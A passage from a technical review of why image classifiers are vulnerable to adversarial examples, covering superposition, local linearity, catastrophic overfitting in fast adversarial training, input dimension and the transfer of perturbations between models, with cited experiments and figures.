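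However, reducing the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 hardly changed robust accuracy, so this overlap cannot be the main reason the networks are vulnerable. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure. The results show that superposition shapes attacks on these networks, but not that it makes the attacks possible.

### Sufficient, necessary or primary

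Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. That weakness could be superposition in networks with little capacity and something else in others.

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of, including the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. If they are right, a network could become robust only by giving up some of the features that superposition lets it store.

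Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM fooled it almost every time, even though it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. Superposition could still be the main cause in deep networks, but the evidence for that is weak. The clearest causal results come from toy models, and Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how important the mechanism is in deep networks in general.

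The main obstacle is that researchers cannot yet control the amount of superposition throughout a real network, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge. They could change robustness and look for an effect on superposition, but not the reverse. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition by changing the network's design, then measuring whether robustness improves.

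## Is near-linear behaviour the cause?

Near-linearity is easier to test than superposition, because researchers can measure it in a full-size network and train the network to be more linear. The claim that near-linearity causes adversarial examples raises the questions of whether linearity is enough to produce them and whether deep networks are close to linear over the distance a perturbation covers.

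### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin answered the first question with a counterexample. They made two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the two classes perfectly, even on new images. Its weights were near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right.

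Suppose the weights are exactly 0 and 1, so that the score is the sum of the 5,000 pixels on the right and the boundary is at 2,500. An image whose right half is white scores 5,000, and a perturbation with ε = 0.01 lowers that by at most 50. Reaching the boundary takes ε = 0.5, which turns the white half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes. The small changes still add up across the pixels, as in the 2014 argument, but the difference between the classes adds up across the same pixels.

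Tanay and Griffin admitted that this example is very artificial, but they disputed the evidence from MNIST. The perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is easy to see and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while the one that fools GoogLeNet is fine-grained and looks like noise. They concluded that the errors of simple linear models do not help explain those of deep networks.

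That conclusion is too strong, because their own unregularised SVM was vulnerable to barely visible, noise-like perturbations. Linear classifiers can have strong adversarial examples, weak ones or none, depending on their weights.

### Which weights make a linear classifier vulnerable

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro worked out when a linear classifier has adversarial examples that keep their true label. They assumed that the true label depends on a weighted sum, w\*·x, while the model uses its own weights, ŵ. They counted only perturbations that leave w\*·x unchanged, which must be perpendicular to w\*. Such a perturbation can move the model's score only through ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ that is also perpendicular to w\*. With a Euclidean budget ε, an attack of this kind exists if and only if

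ε·‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ·x|

If ŵ points exactly along w\*, the left side is zero and no attack exists. The SVM for the half-noise images is close to this case.

For Gaussian inputs of typical length 1, with n values that vary independently, the share of inputs open to attack is

2Φ(ε·√(n(1 − m²))) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z, and m is the cosine similarity between ŵ and w\*. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, the share is 77% for m = 0.9 and 30% for m = 0.99. It would be 99% for an attacker who could also change the true label. These figures slightly understate the problem, because a perturbation can change w\*·x a little without changing the label.

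Under the study's main assumptions, no method can recover w\* exactly from a limited training set, so some inputs always remain vulnerable. Linearity is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples only when the weights also respond to something irrelevant to the true label.

### One gradient step in a random network

The second question has a mathematical answer for networks with random weights, such as those that have not yet been trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

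f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k

The sign of f decides the class. Each of the k hidden units has a random weight vector wᵢ with a length of about 1, a response function ψ such as ReLU, and a random sign aᵢ. The input has n values and a length of √n, so a typical value has a size of about 1. For smooth response functions, the argument runs as follows:

1. **The output is about 1.** Only about 1/√n of the input's length lies along any one wᵢ, so each wᵢ·x is about 1. Adding k terms of that size with random signs gives about √k, which the formula divides by √k.
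2. **The gradient's length is also about 1.** It is a sum of k vectors with random signs, again divided by √k.
3. **The gradient barely changes nearby.** A step of length 1 changes it by only about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.
4. **One step is enough.** Moving a distance of about 1 against the sign of the output changes the output by about 1, and a slightly longer step reverses its sign.

For a photograph with 150,528 values, the input's length is √n, or about 388, so a step of length 1 is about 0.26% of that length. The network can be very complicated over distances comparable to √n and still be almost linear over the distance an attacker needs. Bubeck and colleagues described their theorems as a "theoretical confirmation" of the 2014 hypothesis. ReLU needs a separate argument because its slope jumps at zero. The ReLU proof covers networks with somewhat more hidden units than inputs,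 up to a very large limit.

Montanari and Wu's *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed the upper limit on width, allowed a much wider range of response functions and extended the result to networks with many layers. Their proof also needs less linearity, because the network has to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. They noted that arguments from concentration of measure explain why adversarial examples are common, but not why one gradient step finds them so easily.

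*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proved that a single step also produces adversarial examples for random convolutional networks if their depth is constant and their layers do not widen too quickly. The distance from the original input to the adversarial example is of the same order, essentially the smallest possible.

Training changes the weights, so these theorems do not apply to a finished classifier. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved that training can lead a two-layer ReLU network to a vulnerable solution even when a robust one would fit the same data. One perturbation then works on every training example. But Montanari and Wu point out that this result assumes at most about √n training examples, where n is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, that is 55 examples, while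 the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000.

### What PGD finds and FGSM misses

For full-size trained networks, the evidence comes from experiments. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and PGD could not improve on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared the two attacks in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a max-norm budget of 4/255. They tested the network before and after a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples.

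| Attack | Accuracy of ordinary network | Accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, max-norm version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The ordinary network still classified 38% of the images correctly after FGSM, but for nearly all of these, another perturbation within the same budget caused an error. A linear approximation was therefore good enough to fool the network on most images, but not to describe the whole region an attacker could search. After fine-tuning, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only about 4 points more than one step of FGSM. The fine-tuned network was thus both more robust and more linear, whereas if too much linearity caused the vulnerability, we would expect the more linear network to be less robust.

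### Measuring local linearity

The gap between two attacks is only an indirect sign of nonlinearity. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures nonlinearity directly using gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, whatever the size of the gradient.

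Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image changes. A ReLU network's scores have no curvature inside each linear region, so a measurement at a single point can miss changes in the gradient a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared gradients at points a small distance apart. They found that adversarial fine-tuning had greatly reduced the average curvature on 100 random test images from each of two datasets.

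Another measure, local linearity error, compares actual losses with those a linear function would give. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a version that uses random perturbations. It compares the loss at a point between two perturbed copies of an image with the weighted average of the losses at the copies. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the error was about a hundred times smaller for two robust models than for an ordinary one.

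### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM is much faster than PGD, so it is an attractive way to make examples for adversarial training. But a network trained on FGSM examples can suddenly become almost perfectly resistant to FGSM while losing all resistance to PGD. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. At first, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass.

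FGSM training checks the loss at only one perturbed point per image. The network can lower the loss at that point by bending the loss surface instead of flattening it. Suppose t is the fraction of the full FGSM step taken, and the correct class leads by

lead = 4 − 20t + 20t²

At t = 0, the lead is 4 and falling at a rate of 20, so the linear prediction for the full step is −16. The actual lead at t = 1 is 4, so FGSM fails. At t = 0.5, the lead is −1, so an attacker who takes half the step succeeds.

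Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a network trained with a fixed budget resisted FGSM with a step of 6/255 but was vulnerable to a step of 2/255. They called this "epsilon overfitting". In a linear model, a larger step in a harmful direction could only do more damage.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also traced the bending to a single filter in a very small network, which had one convolutional layer with four filters. During the collapse, this filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Its output on clean images was mostly negative, so the ReLUs after it stayed off. A little noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible.

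### Keeping the linear approximation accurate

If a poor linear approximation causes the collapse, improving the approximation should prevent it. One popular remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this also shortens the average perturbation, and the approximation is better over shorter distances. Supporters of the random start had credited the more varied examples it gives the network. Simply reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 worked about as well. When they stopped training before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.4% with the shorter step, 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with neither.

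They also tested separately whether perturbation sizes need to vary, by training on PGD examples in which every input value changed by exactly 8/255 up or down, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so varied sizes are unnecessary when the attack follows the curvature of the loss. Teymourian and colleagues nevertheless prevented the collapse by varying the step size during FGSM training. This is compatible with the PGD result, because varying the step is another way to check the region that a fixed step skips.

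The most direct test was GradAlign, a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion added to the training loss to keep gradient alignment high. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even with budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, although it made training about three times slower. This is strong evidence that FGSM training fails because the network loses local linearity. Nonlinearity may still not be the cause of adversarial examples in general, since ordinary networks are vulnerable without any FGSM training.

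The starting point of training also matters. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) adapted an already robust image transformer to new classes. FGSM training remained stable at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and even at 32/255 when they trained only the final layer, perhaps because the network could not change its features enough to make the loss much less linear. FGSM and PGD perturbations still differed more as the budget grew, so the linear approximation can get worse with distance even when training does not collapse.

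### The collapse batch by batch

Two studies from 2026 show that the gradients change direction before robustness disappears. Teymourian and colleagues compared the gradient used to make each training example with the gradient at the finished example. In one run, their measure began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD around batch 3,825.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, also found that catastrophic overfitting starts gradually. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy collapsed. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.

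Pan then examined why training does not repair the damage. He kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and moved step by step from the averaged weights to the current ones. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Returning to the robust weights would therefore barely have reduced the training loss. After the collapse, the measured robust accuracy was 86% under a weak PGD attack with three small steps, so this is also a case of gradient masking.

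In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed that the collapsed network treats the FGSM perturbation as a trigger, like the hidden patterns that attackers plant in training data to control a model's answers. One of their networks classified 76.6% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the PGD examples. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so its perturbations can carry information about that label. This account could explain why accuracy is sometimes higher on perturbed images than on clean ones. It is compatible with a bent loss surface, because a network that recognises one perturbation must respond differently to others nearby.

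### The size of the gradient and how fast it changes

The 2014 paper blamed linearity for adversarial examples, yet robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones. An inequality in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) resolves the apparent contradiction. For any perturbation δ within the budget,

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ

where g is the input gradient and γ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes within the budget. Under a max-norm budget, the first term can reach ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the sum from the 2014 argument. It depends on the size of the gradient. The second term depends on how much the gradient changes nearby. A perfectly linear loss has γ = 0 but can still have a huge gradient, so linearity alone gives no protection. If both terms are small, no perturbation within the budget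 can raise the loss much.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived bounds that show how the two quantities combine. Let G be the gradient's Euclidean length, ν the greatest curvature, and c the rise in loss needed to change the label. If the loss is roughly quadratic and the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the shortest successful perturbation has length

(G/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

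As ν approaches zero, this becomes c/G. With c = 1, some values are:

| Gradient length | Curvature | Distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

Making the gradient ten times smaller makes the distance to the error ten times as long if there is no curvature, but barely increases it if curvature is high, because the gradient then grows quickly as the image moves. In real networks, the gradient tends to point towards high curvature. Its cosine similarity with the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

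Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether lower curvature causes robustness or is only a side effect of adversarial training. They fine-tuned ordinary networks with a curvature penalty called CURE, which penalises the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away in the FGSM direction. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. On a larger network, an attack that used no gradients was no more successful than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain in robustness.

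A more recent method also discourages sudden changes in the network's response. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replaced the loss on a perturbed image with an upper bound,

loss(z) + (z′ − z)·∇loss(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²

where z and z′ are the lists of class scores before and after the perturbation, and ∇loss(z) is the gradient with respect to the scores. The last term grows whenever the scores change, even if the network becomes more confident in the correct class, which the ordinary loss rewards. The bound made several fast training methods more robust and their loss surfaces smoother.

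You and Lee's bound discourages large gradients as well as high curvature. CURE probably discourages large gradients too, because a network that is confident in the right answer has a small loss gradient at the original image, and CURE keeps the nearby gradient similar to it. The experiments support reducing curvature to make networks robust, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from smaller gradients.

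## Does vulnerability grow with the size of the input?

In the 2014 argument, the worst perturbation shifts a linear score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. If ordinary scores stayed the same size as n grew, larger images would always be easier to attack. Ordinarily trained neural networks are usually easier to attack with larger images, but the formula does not explain why, because scores and weights also change with n.

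### When the score grows as fast as the shift

Tanay and Griffin objected that the 2014 argument leaves out the growth of the score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, the score w·x also grows in proportion to n. The ratio of the shift to the score then stays constant, so an attacker has to change each pixel by as much as before.

Researchers tested whether vulnerability grows with input size by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which raised the number of pixels from 784 to 40,000. They interpolated the new pixels from the old ones and added noise of up to 0.05 per pixel at both sizes. A linear SVM misclassified 2.7% of digits at either size. To make it misclassify 99%, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel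 was therefore almost the same, at 0.164 and 0.155.

Whether the ratio stays constant depends on how well the weights align with the image. Suppose every weight has size m and a typical pixel value is r. Then each product wᵢxᵢ is about m·r in size.

- If nearly all the products have the same sign, the score is about m·r·n. The ratio of the shift to the score is ε/r, whatever the size of the image.
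- If the signs are effectively random, the products mostly cancel and the score is only about m·r·√n. The ratio is (ε/r)·√n, which grows with the image.

The square root of n is 28 for a 784-pixel digit and 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007 and r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.39 for the digit and 5.4 for the photograph if the signs are random, so the same faint perturbation would leave the label of a typical digit unchanged but reverse that of a typical photograph. If the products all had the same sign, the ratio would be 0.014 for both.

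In Tanay and Griffin's images with one black or white half, the weights are aligned, so enlarging the images would not change the ε of 0.5 needed to reach the boundary. The photograph used earlier to illustrate the linear explanation is close to the random case, since its score was 5, and random signs would typically give about 1.9 and complete alignment about 750. Interpolation keeps whatever alignment a digit already has, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and the SVM gives them similar weights.

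### The input gradient before training

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved that untrained networks of many common designs follow the √n rule. They also corrected the 2014 formula, which treats m as constant. Designers usually give a unit with n inputs random starting weights of about 1/√n, so that its output stays the same size whatever n is. The shift ε·m·n then grows like √n instead of n, while the score stays about the same.

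For a whole network, the corresponding quantity is the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The proof that this sum grows like √n has four steps:

1. The rate at which a class score changes with one input value is a sum over all the paths from that input to the score. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and zero otherwise.
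2. A unit with k inputs starts with weights of mean zero and variance 2/k, and its ReLU is on half the time. Each unit along a path therefore multiplies the expected square of the path's contribution by 2/k × 1/2 = 1/k.
3. The weights are uncorrelated, so the cross terms between different paths average to zero. The expected square of the whole sum is the sum of the expected squares for the separate paths.
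4. Multiplying the factors 1/k along a path gives the probability that a random walk backwards from the score follows that path. Every walk ends at one of the n inputs, so the probabilities add up to 1 and each input's share is 1/n.

A typical entry of the gradient is therefore about 1/√n, and the absolute values of its n entries add up to about √n. The gradient's Euclidean length stays constant, as in the random-network theorems of Bubeck and colleagues. The predicted growth in vulnerability applies when the attacker can change each input value by a fixed amount, so that the Euclidean length of the whole change can grow like √n. If that length is fixed instead, the theorem predicts no growth.

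The proof assumes that the weights are still random, that each ReLU is on or off independently of them, and that all inputs have equivalent connections to the output. It does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-18, which have shortcuts around layers.

Layers that average k neighbouring values are an exception to the √n rule because their weights are fixed at 1/k instead of about 1/√k. In theory, a network that reduced the image only by averaging would not become more vulnerable as n grew. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with and without averaging layers on CIFAR-10. The networks with averaging were more robust and about equally accurate, but their gradients were roughly ten times larger than the theory predicted.

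### Trained networks on enlarged images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the √n rule holds after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to as much as 256 by 256, copying each pixel to fill the space. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at every size, and spaced out the filters so that each covered a similar part of the picture. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images rose linearly with √n, and PGD fooled the networks more often as the images grew. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of a step on an 8-bit scale, so the experiment measured sensitivity rather than a practical threat.

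On the training images, the gradient norm stopped depending on input size even without adversarial training. It still depended on size for test images, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks return to something like their starting behaviour away from the images they were trained on. Adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy on clean images began to fall.

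Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging images by copying pixels does not make them inherently harder to classify robustly. If each pixel becomes a b by b block, a classifier can average each block back to one pixel and then use the best classifier for the small images. Averaging makes any perturbation at least b times shorter in Euclidean length, so this classifier can tolerate perturbations b times as long on the enlarged images, which is the same change per pixel.

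Ordinary training did not produce such a classifier, and networks trained this way on enlarged MNIST digits were much easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks came close to the theoretical result. The Euclidean length of the perturbations they tolerated doubled when the digits grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again at 112. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attributed the ordinary networks' greater vulnerability to the training process.

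The starting weights that remain after training, which Melamed and colleagues studied, could explain why ordinary networks became more vulnerable as inputs grew while Tanay and Griffin's SVM did not. Copies of a pixel always have equal values in natural images, so the data never vary in a direction that raises one copy and lowers another. A network can keep its starting weights in that direction, but an SVM has no starting weights.

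In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song disputed that leftover starting weights are the main cause. They argued that these weights become negligible if training continues to convergence, and found in simulations that making them smaller only slightly improved robustness. In their theory, groups of similar images have small random offsets in the otherwise unused dimensions, and training builds these offsets into the weights.

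They also surrounded MNIST digits with a uniform grey border, which carries no information about the digit. As the border widened, perturbations with a smaller Euclidean norm were enough to fool a convolutional network, until the effect levelled off. Widening the border would not have affected a classifier that ignored it.

Larger images are not always more vulnerable. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) used interpolation to resize images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Robustness mostly fell as the images grew, but under every attack except Carlini–Wagner it was also low for the smallest images. Accuracy on clean images also dropped at the smallest sizes, so Sun and colleagues suspected overfitting.

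### Shrinking detailed images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank their pictures of seeds, food and generated scenes to four sizes, rather than enlarging small images. At each size they trained 16 networks per collection, combining four designs with four methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input. They then attacked every network with a version of PGD tuned to find the smallest perturbation it could.

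They measured perturbations by the mean squared change per input value, ‖δ‖₂²/n, and recorded how large this had to be to fool a network on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. The table gives the square root of this value for the most robust network at each size, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Pixels per side | Input values | Seeds | Food | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
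| 64 | 12,288 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.0084 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.0061 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0086 | 0.0093 | 0.0025 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0066 | 0.0075 | 0.0018 |

From the smallest to the largest input size, the change needed per value fell by a factor of 3.9 for seeds, 2.4 for food and 4.7 for generated pictures. The √n rule predicts a factor of 6.25. Among ordinarily trained networks for food and generated pictures, the factor ranged from about 2.6 to 11.5, so the rule is only a rough guide.

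Whether the larger images were easier to attack depends on how the perturbation is measured. Each value had to change less at 400 pixels than at 64, but the total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 2.9 to 4.6 for seeds, from 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.3 for generated pictures. By that second measure, the decision boundary was no closer for the larger images.

Haldar and colleagues found the same trend under the max norm. They used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side, and ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks were more vulnerable to PGD at higher resolutions. From the smallest images to the largest, the input size n grew 25-fold, but by one estimate the number of independent ways the data varied rose only from about 21 to 23.

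### Targeted attacks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether forcing a particular wrong label becomes harder as images grow. They first extended the inevitability theorems to targeted attacks. For example, if the target class's region fills a tenth of the cube of possible images, at least half of the cube lies within a Euclidean distance of 0.86 of that region, whatever n is. Reaching a chosen class therefore adds at most a fixed distance to the bound, and the added distance per value becomes negligible as n grows. Like the earlier theorems, this one assumes that classes are spread widely through the cube, but the researchers' own measurements of localisation contradict that assumption.

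In the experiments, targeted attacks also needed smaller changes per value on larger images. At 64 pixels, the average targeted attack needed about 1.9 times as large a change as an untargeted one. At 400 pixels, this factor was lower for seeds (1.5) and food (1.6), but not for generated pictures (2.0). Even for the most difficult target class, it never exceeded 2.6, so forcing a particular wrong label takes a fairly modest increase in the size of the change.

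### More dimensions or more detail?

Experiments that enlarge images can give different results from those that shrink them, because only shrinking changes how much information the images contain. Copying pixels to enlarge an image adds input values but no detail. A photograph at 400 pixels a side contains fine patterns that the 64-pixel version has lost, and some of these may be non-robust features. The effect of input size was largest for the generated pictures, where the networks had to identify which image generator had made each one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggested that higher dimension may increase vulnerability more when a task depends on weak clues, such as those that distinguish one generator from another.

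The CLIP results also suggest that the number of network inputs is not the only cause. CLIP resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so the network always had the same number of inputs. Yet for food pictures, the change needed per value fell by a factor of 2.6 between the 64-pixel and 400-pixel versions. One possible reason is that enlarging a small picture also blurs the perturbation, so the attacker can only produce coarse patterns.

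Extra detail can also help a network that has learned to use it robustly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank photographs from 12 groups of ImageNet classes and found that ordinary networks were again more vulnerable at larger sizes. But adversarially trained networks achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports a similar benefit without retraining. Testing one adversarially trained network on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels instead of 224 by 224 raised its clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9%, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 56.1% to 57.3%. Most of the robust gain came from the higher clean accuracy, since about 74% of the correctly classified photographs were still classified correctly under attack at both sizes. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 30.4%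 at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320, even though clean accuracy was higher at 320.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle what causes the trend. For images enlarged by copying pixels, Shafahi and colleagues proved that a classifier that is equally robust per pixel exists at every size, which suggests that the cause lies in the trained classifier. No such proof covers detailed photographs, whose content changes with resolution. Training networks on large but heavily blurred photographs would help separate the effect of more inputs from that of more detail.

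## Why do the same perturbations fool different models?

The size of the input affects how easily a perturbation fools one network, but it does not explain why the same perturbation often fools another network with a different design or different training data. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues presented their account as the first explanation of this transfer. A good explanation also has to account for cases where transfer fails, because some perturbations that fool one model almost every time have little effect on another.

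### One linear classifier behind every network

Moving an input along the gradient causes errors over a wide, unbroken range of distances, so a perturbation made for one model only has to suit a second model roughly. This explains part of transfer, but not why models that misclassify the same altered image tend to give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore hypothesised that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different subsets of the data, so the perturbations that exploit those weights also change little.

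To test this, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" generated adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to two shallow models, a nearly linear softmax classifier and a strongly nonlinear RBF network.

| Second model | Same label as maxout, all maxout errors | Same label as maxout, where both models erred |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |

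Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of examples that transferred at all, about 65% for softmax and 29% for RBF.

The 84.6% agreement fits the hypothesis, since the linear model usually gave the same wrong label as the deep network when both erred. But the RBF network's 54.3% is also far above the 11% expected from a random choice among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network itself behaves partly like a linear model. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so almost any classifier would be more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues did not measure how often the models agree on ordinary mistakes, so the test cannot show which explanation is right. They acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers between models.

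### Counting the directions that two models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many perpendicular directions fool two models at once. Suppose the loss is linear near an image, and a perturbation causes an error if it raises the loss by at least a fraction α of the largest possible rise. Then at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each cause an error, because the squares of their fractions add up to no more than 1. If α is 0.1, for example, there can be up to 100 such directions.

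They tried this on two fully connected MNIST networks with perturbations of Euclidean length 5. On average, they found 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2, although mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

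The two networks' decision boundaries were also close together. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the starting digit, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's. A perturbation of length 5 goes past both. Most pairs of models also had nearby boundaries in random directions and in the direction of a digit from another class. Nearby boundaries explain why a perturbation transfers, but not why separately trained models have such similar boundaries.

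### A perturbation made without a model

A perturbation that transfers between models can come from the training data alone. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average MNIST 3 and the average 7, then moved each test digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. They used no model or gradient, and a person could still read the digits.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
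|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The result supports the 2014 hypothesis, because the difference between the class averages is the direction that a simple linear classifier would use. The convolutional network is a partial exception, because its hidden layers preserved that direction less well and it made the fewest errors.

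The same researchers then constructed a case in which transfer fails. On ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier. The researchers then changed two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear classifier could not use the pair, but the quadratic one could multiply the two values. Small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. The attack on the quadratic classifier changed the signs of the central pixels, which the linear classifier could not use. Two accurate but fragile models may therefore not share a weakness if they have learned different patterns.

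### Shared features and shared interference

Under the feature explanation, perturbations transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with their relabelled images, in which a faint perturbation made with a ResNet-50 was the only clue to the assigned label. They trained five network designs on these images. The designs that did better on normal test images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

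Five designs is a small sample, and a design similar to ResNet-50 might do well on the relabelled images and be easy to fool for some other reason. Nakkiran's perturbations, by contrast, hardly transferred and taught a new network nothing useful. Thus the perturbations that transferred were also the ones that carried useful patterns.

Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to superposition. In their toy model, the feature directions affect the best attack only through their overlaps. Rotating all the directions together leaves the overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose features differ only by a rotation have the same best attack.

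One study trained small networks to store seven classes in two dimensions, and varied which classes tended to have evidence occur together in the training data. When each input was independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

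The rise is large, but the data changed along with the arrangement of features, and the networks were tiny. For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues showed only that separate training runs produce similar overlaps between classes, with correlations between runs of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. They did not report whether attacks transferred more often between classifiers with more similar overlaps.

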